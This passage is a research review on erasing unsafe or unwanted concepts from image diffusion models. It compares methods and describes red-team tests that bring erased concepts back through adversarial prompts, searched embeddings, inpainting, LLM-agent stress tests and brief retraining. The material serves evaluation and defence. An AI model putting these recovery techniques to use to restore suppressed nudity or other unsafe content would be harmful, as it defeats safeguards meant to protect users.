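How offensive a prompt sounds is a poor guide to whether its picture will be unsafe. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, had three experts check 8,015 pictures from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 for nudity, violence and horror. One of the four prompt sets came from 4chan. An automatic rater scored every prompt in it as highly toxic, but only 23% of the pictures were unsafe, perhaps because many of the prompts were opinions that described little to draw. For a set of 30 template prompts, mostly rated much milder, 76% of the pictures were unsafe.

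Researchers also test edited generators with adversarial prompts, often found by a search program. These prompts are more effective on some generators than others. Zheng and colleagues report that, before editing, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced sexual content in 58% of cases on one such set, UnlearnDiff, while the newer Z-Image did so in only 18%. A low rate on this set after editing is therefore weaker evidence that the edit worked for Z-Image than for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

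Researchers usually check for nudity with NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. They decide which parts count and how high the score must be. For example, an exposed chest detected with a confidence of 0.5 counts as nudity if the threshold is 0.4, but not if it is 0.6. NudeNet doesn't detect violence, or sexual content in which everyone is dressed.

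For wider categories of unsafe content, many studies use Q16, a general classifier of inappropriate pictures. Q16 and NudeNet can give very different results for the same method. In Zheng and colleagues' results for sexual prompts from I2P, ESD lowered the hit rate from 34.7% to 31.2% when measured with NudeNet (an erasure proportion of 10%) and from 54.5% to 16.4% when measured with Q16 (70%). The classifier may not be the only difference, since some figures for older methods follow the protocols of earlier papers.

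CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions, can check a picture for any concept that has a name by comparing it with a list of labels and picking the closest. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP for much of EraseBench, its benchmark of damage to related concepts, and some of its figures show how these checks can go wrong. CLIP recognised a goat in only 37% of the unedited generator's pictures for "goat", but recognised 98% of those for "Nubian goat". For "seal", the score rose from 53% before editing to 74% after Unified Concept Editing was used to erase seals. The edit is unlikely to have made the generator better at drawing seals, so the labels or the prompts probably made the scores unreliable.

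A vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question, can also judge whether the picture shows the concept. Chen and colleagues compared several judges with their human labels and chose a vision-language model because it was accurate and needed only a written description of the target. It was also more sensitive than a rival classifier, which they found conservative. People also disagree about whether a picture shows the concept, especially when the picture is abstract or artistic.

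Specialised classifiers are the standard choice for celebrities and artists, but they can identify only those in their training data. All these evaluation methods also count an edit as successful if it damages the picture so badly that nothing in it is recognisable. Evaluations therefore need to measure what the generator can still draw as well as the hit rate.

### The NeurIPS 2025 comparison

In work presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Chen and colleagues tested 13 methods, counting variants separately, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the settings suggested in the original papers. They gave the text-based methods 14 terms to erase together, including "nudity" and "disturbing". They gave the methods that also need images 600 images generated from the same terms.

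The table gives the erasure proportion for ten of the 13. It also gives the FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. A lower FID is better.

| Method | Ordinary prompts, three themes | Adversarial prompts, nudity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum strength | 92% | 94% | 33.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 71% | 92% | 22.2 |
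| SalUn | 64% | 74% | 24.7 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium strength | 58% | 3% | 24.0 |
| MACE | 34% | 92% | 51.2 |
| Concept ablation | 29% | 4% | 19.3 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 26% | 49% | 33.7 |
| ESD-x | 8% | 11% | 18.6 |
| SPM | 6% | 1% | 19.4 |
| ESD-u | 5% | 44% | 17.8 |

SalUn uses unsafe pictures to find the weights that matter most for the concept, then retrains those weights to link the concept to safe pictures. SPM attaches a small add-on to the network and weakens the add-on's effect on prompts that are far from the target concept in meaning.

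Safe Latent Diffusion at full strength suppressed the most in both tests, but it is applied at run time, so private users can leave it out. Among the methods that change the weights, AdvUnlearn did best but took the longest to train. ESD scored below zero on the 4chan prompts.

ESD was designed to erase one concept at a time, and Chen and colleagues attribute its low score in the first column to settings that need adjusting for each concept, so that score does not show that ESD hardly works. For the adversarial test they used versions edited for a single theme, and ESD-u and MACE did far better, even though the prompts were harder.

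The methods that change weights were worst at suppressing horror. Nudity and violence usually involve definite things, such as body parts or blood, whereas a picture can be frightening through its mood alone. Extra training pictures helped SalUn, but MACE and concept ablation did about as well with 20 pictures as with 1,000.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether methods for removing nudity removed too much. They subtracted the erasure proportion for harmless body parts, such as feet and armpits, from the proportion for breasts, genitals and buttocks, so a precise method should score well above zero. Safe Latent Diffusion at medium strength scored 12 percentage points and ESD-x scored 10. SalUn scored −6 because it removed a larger proportion of the harmless parts than of the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that SalUn had learned to associate the whole human body with nudity.

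The same methods get quite different scores in other studies. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) used the 200 I2P prompts most likely to produce nudity. The table compares its results with those of Chen and colleagues for all of I2P and those of Zheng and colleagues for sexual content. All three studies used Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | All of I2P, three themes | I2P, sexual content, NudeNet | 200 nudity prompts |
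|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6–10% | 10% | 93% |
| SPM | 7% | 64% | 59% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 23% | 76% | 93.5% |
| MACE | 33% | 80% | 89.5% |

ESD ranks last or nearly last in two of the studies and about level with the best of the four methods in the third. Even within one study, the ranking can depend on the settings the testers chose for their rivals' methods.

### Newer methods and newer generators

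The best results of 2026 are much stronger. Zheng and colleagues tested OPSD-Erase, the method that trains on the edited model's own partly generated pictures, on an old and a new generator. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it cut the share of pictures with sexual content on I2P prompts from 34.7% to 0.5%, compared with 1.7% for AdvUnlearn and 7.1% for MACE. On four sets of adversarial prompts, it lowered the rate from between 58% and 83% to 2% or less. The model's FID was 27.2 both before and after the edit.

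Two of those four rates were exactly zero, but the prompt sets are small. The percentages for one set, Ring-A-Bell, are consistent with a total of 79 prompts. Even with no hits in 79 tries, the true rate could be nearly 4%.

Z-Image produced less sexual content before editing. OPSD-Erase lowered its rate on I2P from 10.6% to 1.1%. Two other methods did almost as well. Differential Vector Erasure, which steers at run time, lowered the rate to 1.5%, and a version of ESD adapted to the new architecture lowered it to 1.8%. The methods differed more on the adversarial Ring-A-Bell prompts, where the adapted ESD let through 19%, Differential Vector Erasure 7.6% and OPSD-Erase 1.3%.

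Erasing several kinds of unsafe content at once, from hate to self-harm, was harder. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, OPSD-Erase reduced the overall rate from 35.6% to 4.0%, compared with 5.6% for MACE and 12.2% for ESD. On Z-Image, the adapted ESD reached a lower rate than OPSD-Erase, 1.3% against 4.1%, but damaged the generator far more. The score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects with the right number, colour and position, fell from 61 to 14 with ESD and to 55 with OPSD-Erase.

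Zheng and colleagues also erased everyday objects, because judges recognise these more reliably than unsafe content and because they usually appear far more often in a model's training data. They replaced cats with dogs in Z-Image, then tested prompts that resembled the training prompts and prompts with new wording, half of them in Chinese. With the adapted ESD, cats still appeared in 14% of pictures for the familiar wording and 52% for the new wording, compared with 0% and 0.5% for OPSD-Erase. OPSD-Erase also removed ten objects from one model, either all together or one after another, without bringing the earlier ones back.

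These results cover text prompts only, and leave uploaded pictures and further training to recovery tests.

### Tests run by language-model agents

A fixed list of prompts can't adapt when an edit blocks it. Xue, Chen and colleagues (July 2026) described STACE in *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*. In this system, several language-model agents plan a test, criticise the plan, write the code, run it and use the results to plan the next test. They tested it on ten concepts, each erased with ESD from a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and allowed 100 pictures per concept.

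The agents' prompts brought back the erased concept in 51.1% of the pictures, compared with 12.6% when GPT-5 wrote prompts in one go. The agents' lead over the best rival test was largest for Van Gogh, where the rates were 90% and 57%. They also did better on two concepts that other tests rarely brought back: Mickey Mouse (20% against 11%) and Superman (17% against 12%).

The agents had the highest average, but other testers did better on some concepts. The agents reached 67% for nudity, compared with 84% for the older Ring-A-Bell method, and 20% for violence, compared with 69% for another automated tester. Their overall lead is also smaller than reported. The paper gives Ring-A-Bell an average of 45.9%, but the method's ten rates in the same table average 48.9%. The corrected gap is about two percentage points, which could easily be chance. Agents therefore seem more useful as an addition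 to existing tests than as a replacement.

For other methods, Xue and colleagues report the share of the agents' test ideas that succeeded, meaning that at least one of an idea's ten pictures showed the concept. By this generous measure, 68% of the ideas succeeded against SPM, 57% against Unified Concept Editing, 50% against SalUn and 34% against MACE. Longer training with ESD lowered the rate from 68% to 39%, and the rate on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, was 32.5%. Part of the difference comes from software trouble, since only 73% of the tests for MACE ran, and just under half of those succeeded. Even so, the agents found at least one erasure failure for every combination of method and concept except Superman under MACE, usually within the first few attempts.

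### What happens to kittens and tigers

An edit that erases "cat" should also remove kittens but leave tigers intact. Amara and colleagues tested whether five methods achieve this on Stable Diffusion. One of them, Receler, adds small "eraser" layers after the cross-attention layers and trains them with adversarial prompts. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the requested animal after each method erased "cat". The first three animals should score low and the last two high.

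| Method | Cat | Kitten | British Shorthair | Tiger | Panther |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 84% |
| ESD | 14% | 29% | 47% | 94% | 42% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 47% | 73% | 64% | 90% | 68% |
| Receler | 5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 15% |
| MACE | 7% | 31% | 45% | 86% | 45% |
| AdvUnlearn | 19% | 87% | 37% | 99% | 77% |

None of the five methods removed both cats and kittens while sparing tigers and panthers. Receler removed almost all kittens, but also most tigers and panthers. Unified Concept Editing did comparatively little harm to the big cats, but left nearly half the cats and most of the kittens. ESD and MACE kept the tigers but lost about half of the panthers. AdvUnlearn came closest to sparing both wild animals, but a user could get around it by typing "kitten". This is surprising because AdvUnlearn trains against reworded prompts, but the attack it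 uses in training changes only a few pieces of the target prompt and may never have produced that word.

Hot-air balloons and houses still scored 100% with every method, so a retention test using only unrelated objects would have missed all this damage.

The same pattern held on average over ten erased concepts, most of them animals. CLIP recognised concepts that looked similar to the erased one, but were meant to be kept, in 85% of the unedited model's pictures. The rate dropped to about 65% for ESD, Receler, MACE and AdvUnlearn, but only to 83% for Unified Concept Editing, which was also the worst at removing the target. A second evaluation, based on questions about the picture, also showed that related objects went missing, but it ranked the methods differently, with AdvUnlearn slightly ahead of Unified Concept Editing on a smaller set of concepts.

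Even when an edited model produces the right animal, the picture may look worse. Amara and colleagues showed 11 people 50 pairs of pictures of retained concepts, one from the unedited model and one from a model edited with Unified Concept Editing. They tended to prefer the unedited pictures and found fewer distortions in them. A separate group gave similar answers about AdvUnlearn. Both groups were small, and the first came from the researchers' own institution, but an automatic measure also showed more distortion in the edited pictures.

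Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested the erasure of whole categories in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. After six methods had each erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles, such as a car or a red car, still produced a vehicle in 92% to 95% of pictures, compared with 96% before editing. In seven of their eleven categories, no method got the rate below 80%. Whether this counts as failure depends on what the edit was meant to do, but someone who erases "weapon" presumably doesn't want the model to keep drawing rifles.

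Here too, erasing a concept damaged related ones, and the closest were damaged most. Erasing "blue couch" left every edited model unable to draw a blue chair. Across all the concepts the models should have kept, recognition fell from 92% to 67% with Unified Concept Editing and to between 53% and 58% with the other five methods.

### Stray colours and missing objects

After a model is edited to erase an object, attributes meant for that object can appear on another one. For example, if couches have been erased and a user asks for "a blue couch and a potted plant", the couch may vanish and the plant may turn blue. Saha and colleagues call this attribute leakage. They measured it with prompts that named an erased object with an attribute (a size, colour or material) and a retained object without one, then checked whether the retained object was drawn with that attribute.

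This happens in 35% of pictures from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. After erasure, the rate was 52% for Unified Concept Editing, 57% for RECE, 59% for MACE, 60% for AdvUnlearn and 61% for both ESD and SPM. Four judges gave nearly the same figures, so the result doesn't depend on one detector.

In attention maps for a prompt about a wooden bench and a bird, the word "wooden" originally acted on the area of the bench. After benches were erased from the model, "wooden" acted on the bird instead, and the model drew a wooden bird. This may happen because the attention formula makes the words' weights add up to one, so any weight "bench" loses has to go to the other words in the prompt, including "wooden".

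Komaei Koma and colleagues tested whether erasure also damages a model's ability to combine several things in one picture. They gave harmless prompts, such as "a green banana and a brown dog", to 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had been edited to remove nudity. They ran GenEval on 12 of them. The table shows some of the results, where "nudity removed" refers to the 200 I2P prompts.

| Method | Nudity removed | FID | One object correct | Two objects correct |
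|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0% | 17.9 | 93% | 35% |
| SPM | 59% | 18.0 | 95% | 32% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 18.3 | 94% | 34% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 93.5% | 18.2 | 93% | 27% |
| ESD | 93% | 18.0 | 90% | 24% |
| MACE | 89.5% | 18.8 | 90% | 24% |
| SalUn | 100% | 23.0 | 33% | 4% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 73.1 | 6% | 0.3% |

Most of the edited models could still draw a single object, but they were worse at drawing two. ESD and MACE lost almost a third of the unedited model's ability to draw two objects. FID barely changed, because a picture can be as realistic as before and still lack one of the requested objects. EraseDiff removed all the nudity, but it drew much the same figure in the centre of the picture whatever the prompt asked for.

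On a second benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, scores averaged over the 17 models fell by 41% for the position of objects in the picture and 29% for colour, but only 10% for shape. Several methods improved the shape score.

The most informative test used prompts close to the erased concept. Komaei Koma and colleagues removed the nudity from prompts, so that "a naked man" became "a man", and measured how well the pictures matched the new text. The score fell by 2% for Unified Concept Editing, 9% for ESD, 37% for MACE and 74% for SalUn. Users who ask for ordinary pictures of people would be the most likely to notice such an edit.

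ACE is the exception. It removed nearly all the nudity, and its GenEval score rose slightly, but its score for position on the other benchmark fell by 31% and its score on the rewritten prompts fell by 15%. Still, its results show that a model can strongly suppress a concept without losing its ability to combine objects.

### Why suppression and retention pull against each other

An image generator draws cats and panthers with many of the same features, such as fur, whiskers and a certain way of lying down, and their names have similar vectors. Researchers call such representations entangled. An edit strong enough to catch every way of asking for a cat has to act on what those requests have in common, much of which panthers share, so it affects panthers too. A weaker edit that acts on little more than the word "cat" leaves panthers intact, but the generator can still draw a cat when asked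 for a kitten.

Closed-form edits provably move a retained concept further the more it overlaps with the target, as in the earlier example of Van Gogh and Gauguin. No such proof covers fine-tuning in general, but the experiments suggest the same pattern. Receler, which removed the most kittens, also did the most damage to tigers.

Listing tigers among the retained concepts helps, but retaining more concepts can weaken the erasure. Amara and colleagues erased "cat" several times, each time adding another similar animal to the list of retained concepts. As the list grew, the retained animals improved, though some distortions remained. Cats also gradually came back, much as protecting Gauguin left more of Van Gogh in the worked example. Choosing the anchor concept carefully didn't reliably solve the problem either.

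Nudity is especially hard to separate from other concepts, because a model that can draw people, skin and the shape of a body, as it must for other pictures, has most of what it needs to draw a naked person. This fits with Friedrich and colleagues' finding that unsafe scenes can be put together from harmless parts. To prevent this, an edit would have to damage the model's ability to draw the parts or to combine them, and SalUn appears to have damaged both.

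The way an edit groups its targets can ease the conflict between removing a concept and preserving others. Amara and colleagues scored pictures of retained concepts on a measure where higher values mean fewer distortions. The pictures scored 72 when a concept was erased alone, 78 when it was erased with its synonyms, and 71 when it was erased with unrelated targets. Saha and colleagues found that erasing "red couch", "large couch" and dozens of other variants one after another removed couches more thoroughly than erasing them all at once.

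### Claims of a better trade-off

Several groups reply that the conflict comes largely from crude methods. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, argue that earlier edits move the target too far. Their method, PPAA, moves it only until it passes a limit. Let p_e be the vector for the target, p_g the vector for a more general concept, W₀ and W the old and new attention matrices, and sim the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The two main parts of the training loss are

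$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{push}}=\max\bigl(\text{sim}(Wp_e,W_0p_e)-m_{\text{push}},\,0\bigr)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pull}}=\max\Bigl(m_{\text{pull}}-\frac{\text{sim}(Wp_e,W_0p_g)}{\text{sim}(W_0p_e,W_0p_g)},\,0\Bigr)$$

The push stops once the edited target's similarity to the original target is below m_push. The pull acts only if the target's similarity to the general concept falls below a fraction, m_pull, of its original value. For example, "nurse" might have a similarity of 0.9 to "professional", and "street performer" only 0.4. If m_pull is 0.8, the edited versions must keep similarities of at least 0.72 and 0.32. A single fixed limit would be too strict for "street performer" or too loose for "nurse".

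In the PPAA paper's tests on celebrities, artistic styles and well-known characters or products, no rival method beat PPAA at both erasing the target concept and preserving others. The tests deliberately included concepts similar to the target that no method had seen during training, such as Will Smith when the target was Barack Obama. On nudity, PPAA performed about as well as DUO.

Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, criticise the lists of concepts that people or language models draw up in advance, because they miss words that lead the generator to the target and leave out related concepts that need protection. Their method, PARSE, ranks every word in the text encoder's vocabulary by how closely its effect on the generator matches the target's. It then removes only the target's directions that the retained words don't share. If a search finds another input that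 brings the target back, PARSE erases that too, unless doing so would affect the retained words. Saha and colleagues report robust erasure without a loss of quality.

The results for OPSD-Erase support a similar claim, since its hit rates were very low and its FID hardly changed. However, the three were not tested in the same way.

| Method | Generators | Erased concepts | Judge of suppression | Measure of loss |
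|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPSD-Erase | Stable Diffusion 1.4, Z-Image | Sexual and other unsafe content, everyday objects | NudeNet, Q16, a vision-language model | FID and CLIP score on the older model; GenEval and others on Z-Image |
| PPAA | Stable Diffusion 1.4, FLUX | Celebrities, styles, characters and products, nudity | A different classifier for each category | CMMD |
| PARSE | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Nudity, styles, objects | Success rate of attacks | FID |

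The results of the three studies can't be compared directly, even though all three erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, because they used different judges and different measures of what else the model lost. For example, CMMD is a newer alternative to FID that should agree better with human opinion, but CMMD scores can't be converted into FID scores.

These tests don't fully resolve the critics' objections either. Zheng and colleagues measured the loss on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with FID and a CLIP score, but FID barely changed when other edited models lost the ability to draw two objects. They did use GenEval on Z-Image, where the score fell modestly, by about 4% after they removed sexual content and by 10% after they removed all the unsafe categories. When they erased cats, they measured the side effects on general prompts, not on tigers and panthers. Chatthee and colleagues did test close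 neighbours for celebrities and styles, but they measured only general quality for nudity and characters because no standard set of neighbours existed.

PARSE comes with a combined score, BEUS, which is meant to be high only if a model both resists attacks and keeps its quality. It turns the attack success rate (ASR, in percent) and the FID into values between 0 and 1 and takes their harmonic mean:

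$$a=1-\frac{\text{ASR}}{100},\qquad f=\frac{1}{1+\log(1+\text{FID})},\qquad \text{BEUS}=\frac{2af}{a+f}$$

The logarithm makes the score rather insensitive to image quality. With natural logarithms, a model that blocks every attack scores 0.317 even if it can hardly draw anything and its FID is 73, as bad as that of the collapsed EraseDiff. A model that still draws normally, with the unedited FID of 17.9, and blocks 40% of attacks scores slightly lower, at 0.311.

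## Is the concept gone, or does the model only avoid it?

A generator that never draws a church when asked for one may have lost the ability, or it may still be able to draw one from some other input. A coherent picture of something else doesn't prove that the ability is gone, because a diffusion model draws something coherent even from a string of random letters.

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu and colleagues call the two possibilities guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. In avoidance, the edit changes how the prompt steers the picture, but the model can still draw the concept. Destruction makes pictures of the concept unlikely whatever the input, so a model steered towards a church draws the nearest thing it still can. If this is right, avoidance should fail once someone finds another way to get the model to draw the concept, while destruction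 should hold but do more damage to other concepts.

### Searching for another way in

Lu and colleagues used seven editing methods to erase ten objects (among them golf balls, churches and French horns) and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then tested whether other inputs, visual context or further training could bring the erased concepts back. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column shows the recognition rate for unrelated concepts, which should stay high.

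| Method | Plain prompt | Searched wording | Searched vector | Unfinished picture | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
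| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |

The tests require different kinds of access. Anyone can type a plain prompt. The two search tests require a copy of the edited model, which a program uses to look for an input that brings back the concept, either wording or the vector that the text encoder would normally supply. The noise test requires control over the program that runs the model, and the unfinished-picture test requires both the edited model and the original.

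With plain prompts, all seven edits look successful compared with the unedited model, where the classifier recognised the concepts in about 78% of pictures. Under the vector search, their results differ widely. The search raised recognition from 4.4% to 71.2% for Unified Concept Editing, almost the original level, but only from 0.0% to 6.3% for STEREO. However, STEREO's accuracy on unrelated concepts was 52.8%, against 75.0% for Unified Concept Editing. The three methods that best resisted the vector search did the most damage to unrelated concepts, as expected from the distinction between removing a concept and only avoiding it.

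After erasure with RECE, text prompts found by search revived the concepts only 7.2% of the time, about as often as after gradient ascent, but a vector found by search revived them 58.2% of the time. A developer who ran only the prompt test would have put RECE in the wrong group.

Even a high score in the vector search doesn't prove that the model kept the concept whole. The weights stay fixed during the search, so the model must already be able to draw whatever appears, but it may be assembling a golf ball from "small", "white", "round" and "dimpled". Friedrich and colleagues' unsafe scenes may have formed the same way. The difference hardly matters for safety if the picture appears either way, but it matters for designing an edit, because destroying a stored concept won't help if the model can still build the picture from its parts.

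### Showing the model part of the picture

Some recovery tests give the model visual context instead of a better prompt. In the inpainting test, Lu and colleagues covered part of a picture of the erased concept and had the edited model fill the gap. The vector search had reached only 6.2% against the task-vector edit, but the model with that edit still filled in a recognisable version of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

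The classifier's scores for this test are hard to use because they cover the whole picture, including the part that was not masked. They fell only from 77.7% for the unedited model to between 61.7% and 69.1% for the edited ones. CLIP similarity inside the masked area is more informative. It was 29.5 for the unedited model, 22.7 for STEREO, 23.9 for ESD-u, 24.8 for gradient ascent and about 26 to 27 for the other four. By this measure, ESD-u removed more of the concept than gradient ascent did, although the other tests suggest that ESD-u only avoids the concept and gradient ascent destroys it.

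In the unfinished-picture test, the original model did the first denoising steps and the edited model did the rest. The table shows results when the original model did a fifth of the steps. When it did only a tenth, recognition was 3.2% for STEREO and 42.7% for Unified Concept Editing.

A method can pass one of these tests and fail another because the tests introduce the concept at different places in the network. A searched vector introduces it through cross-attention, as an ordinary prompt does. A partly covered photograph introduces it through the image. Self-attention can then continue the pattern without any word for it, much as it contributed car features when the prompt didn't contain "car". An unfinished picture already has an outline, so an edit that works mainly by steering the early steps away from the concept acts too late. That would explain STEREO's jump from 3.2% to 21.2%.

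But part of that jump may come from the original model, because the longer it runs, the more of the concept is already in the image. Lu and colleagues had no comparison model that had never learned the concept, so it is unknown how often such a model would finish a French horn that another model had begun.

The noise test adds extra randomness at each step, so that the image can move further from its usual path, and keeps the best of several results. It recovered less than the vector search on average, but it sometimes succeeded where both searches had failed, including on churches erased with gradient ascent and STEREO. No single test therefore gives a safe upper limit on how much of an erased concept can be recovered.

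Lu and colleagues also examined what the models generated in place of the target as each edit was made stronger. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one substitute, while ESD produced varied images. This fits the distinction between removing a concept and avoiding it, but they acknowledge that avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute. Concept ablation, for example, is designed to replace Grumpy Cat with an ordinary cat.

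### How little training brings a concept back

Someone who has the weights can also train the model further. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then tried two ways of restoring each one, one based on its name and the other on a few pictures of it.

| Edit | Before the edit | After the edit | Retrained with the name | Retrained with pictures |
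|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

The percentages show how often a classifier recognised the object. Name-based retraining undid ESD completely. The process took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card when Liu and Zhang timed it for one object, the cassette player.

Liu and Zhang conclude that the edits had left the concepts dormant. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a model can learn something new from a small set of pictures within minutes, as the LoRAs of little-known people show. Recovery after a few minutes of retraining is therefore weak evidence that anything had survived, unless a model that never knew the object takes much longer to learn it. Liu and Zhang didn't make that comparison. The name-based retraining would be better evidence because it used no pictures of the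 object, but the formula for its training target doesn't specify whether the guidance comes from the edited model or the original. If it comes from the original, the retraining copies the concept back in.

The practical result stands in either case. A person who has the weights and wants the concept back can have it within minutes.

### Concepts that return after harmless training

An erased concept can return even when nobody is trying to restore it. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the edited models on harmless pictures that didn't include the target. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained the model on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. The table shows how often the target appeared before and after this extra training.

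| Method | 100 celebrities | Three kinds of object | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

Three of the smaller changes mean little because the methods had removed little to begin with. SalUn had hardly erased the objects, and neither SalUn nor Unified Concept Editing had done much about unsafe content. For Iron Man, whom the researchers erased separately, the rate rose less, from 0% to 10% with ESD and from 10% to 27% with MACE, and it did not rise with Unified Concept Editing. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the results for celebrities were much the same, with the rate rising from 29% to 93% with ESD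 and staying below 1% with Unified Concept Editing.

These results don't match the division between methods that destroy a concept and methods that only make the model avoid it. Automated searches for inputs recover the most from models edited with Unified Concept Editing, but its erasures were the most stable under harmless training. EraseDiff severely damaged the generator in the tests described earlier, yet after harmless training it lost nearly all its effect on objects. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that Unified Concept Editing lasts because it maps a name directly to something more general, such as "a person". Pictures of other celebrities have captions with other names, so training on them probably does little to undo that link. Unsafe content has no single name, and the method removed it poorly even before the harmless training.

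They also analysed a simplified, linear diffusion model. Let C be the directions in which the weights used to represent the erased concept, and S the directions in which the new pictures pull the weights. If the edit has removed everything in C, the training signal that falls back into C is at least

$$\|P_C\nabla\mathcal{L}_t\|\ \ge\ 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma(S,C)}$$

where α_t is close to 1 for a nearly clean picture and close to 0 for nearly pure noise, and γ measures the overlap. Suppose S and C each consist of one direction and the angle between them is 60 degrees. The overlap γ is then 0.25 (the squared cosine of the angle), and at a step where α_t is 0.36 the bound is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. Training on the new pictures therefore pushes the model back towards the concept, although none of them shows it.

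The bound doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that any overlap makes some return of the concept inevitable. With several directions, γ is the smallest overlap among them, so if even one direction in the new pictures has no overlap with the concept, γ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The analysis also assumes a linear generator, and real generators aren't linear. It offers a plausible reason for the return, but the evidence that the concept returns comes from the measurements.

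Harmless training matters because it is an ordinary part of using these models. A publisher might download an edited generator, train it on its own illustrations and put the result in a children's app. Neither the publisher nor the children are looking for nudity, and the publisher may assume that the original developer has dealt with it. The usual quality checks wouldn't show if it reappeared. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models edited with 11 different methods, and FID, a standard measure of image quality, improved in every case.

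An erased concept occasionally reappears even when the prompt doesn't name it. After fine-tuning, some of Suriyakumar and colleagues' models generated an erased object, such as a car, when the prompt asked for a retained one, such as an aeroplane. This happened for less than 1% of prompts with every method, and for none with three of them.

### Does the same happen in newer generators?

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, used people instead of an automatic detector to judge the pictures. They erased unsafe content with Unified Concept Editing and then fine-tuned the models on 1,220 pictures in the style of the manga series *Naruto*. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the edit reduced the number of unsafe pictures from 10 in 50 to 2, but after fine-tuning with LoRA there were 11. But Stable Diffusion's own safety filter blacked out seven pictures before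 fine-tuning and four afterwards, so some of the nine additional unsafe pictures could be ones that the filter had previously hidden.

The test of FLUX did not involve the filter. The edit reduced unsafe pictures from 11 in 50 to 3, and fine-tuning the edited model raised the number to 7. An unedited FLUX with the same fine-tuning produced 9. The increase after fine-tuning is in the same direction as in the older model, but a change from 3 to 7 in 50 could easily be chance.

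Alam and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, mostly on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but with some methods on SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. They describe a "general safety collapse" after harmless fine-tuning. Their robustness score is

$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

where Δ is the rise in the harmfulness score, in percentage points. No change therefore gives 0.5, and anything higher means that the model became safer. AdvUnlearn's score of 0.159 after training on everyday photographs looks disastrous, but it corresponds to a rise of only 1.7 points. ESD's 0.684 corresponds to a *fall* of 0.8 points. The lowest score for any method, 0.011 for AdvUnlearn on adversarial prompts, implies a rise of about 4.5 points. On FLUX, where they tested ESD and Unified Concept Editing, no implied rise reached one point.

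ESD's unsafe rate rose by 29 points in Suriyakumar and colleagues' experiment, so the studies disagree about the size of the problem. The prompts probably explain part of the disagreement. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose prompts that usually produced unsafe pictures, and their training pictures came from harmless prompts in the same collection. Alam and colleagues trained on everyday photographs, on captions in four other languages, and on artistic and medical pictures. It is well established that erased concepts, especially celebrities and objects, can return after harmless training in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. The measured effects in FLUX are small or uncertain, and neither study of it tested celebrities. The newest generators tested, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, date from 2024, so the evidence doesn't yet cover newer ones such as Z-Image.

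### Defences

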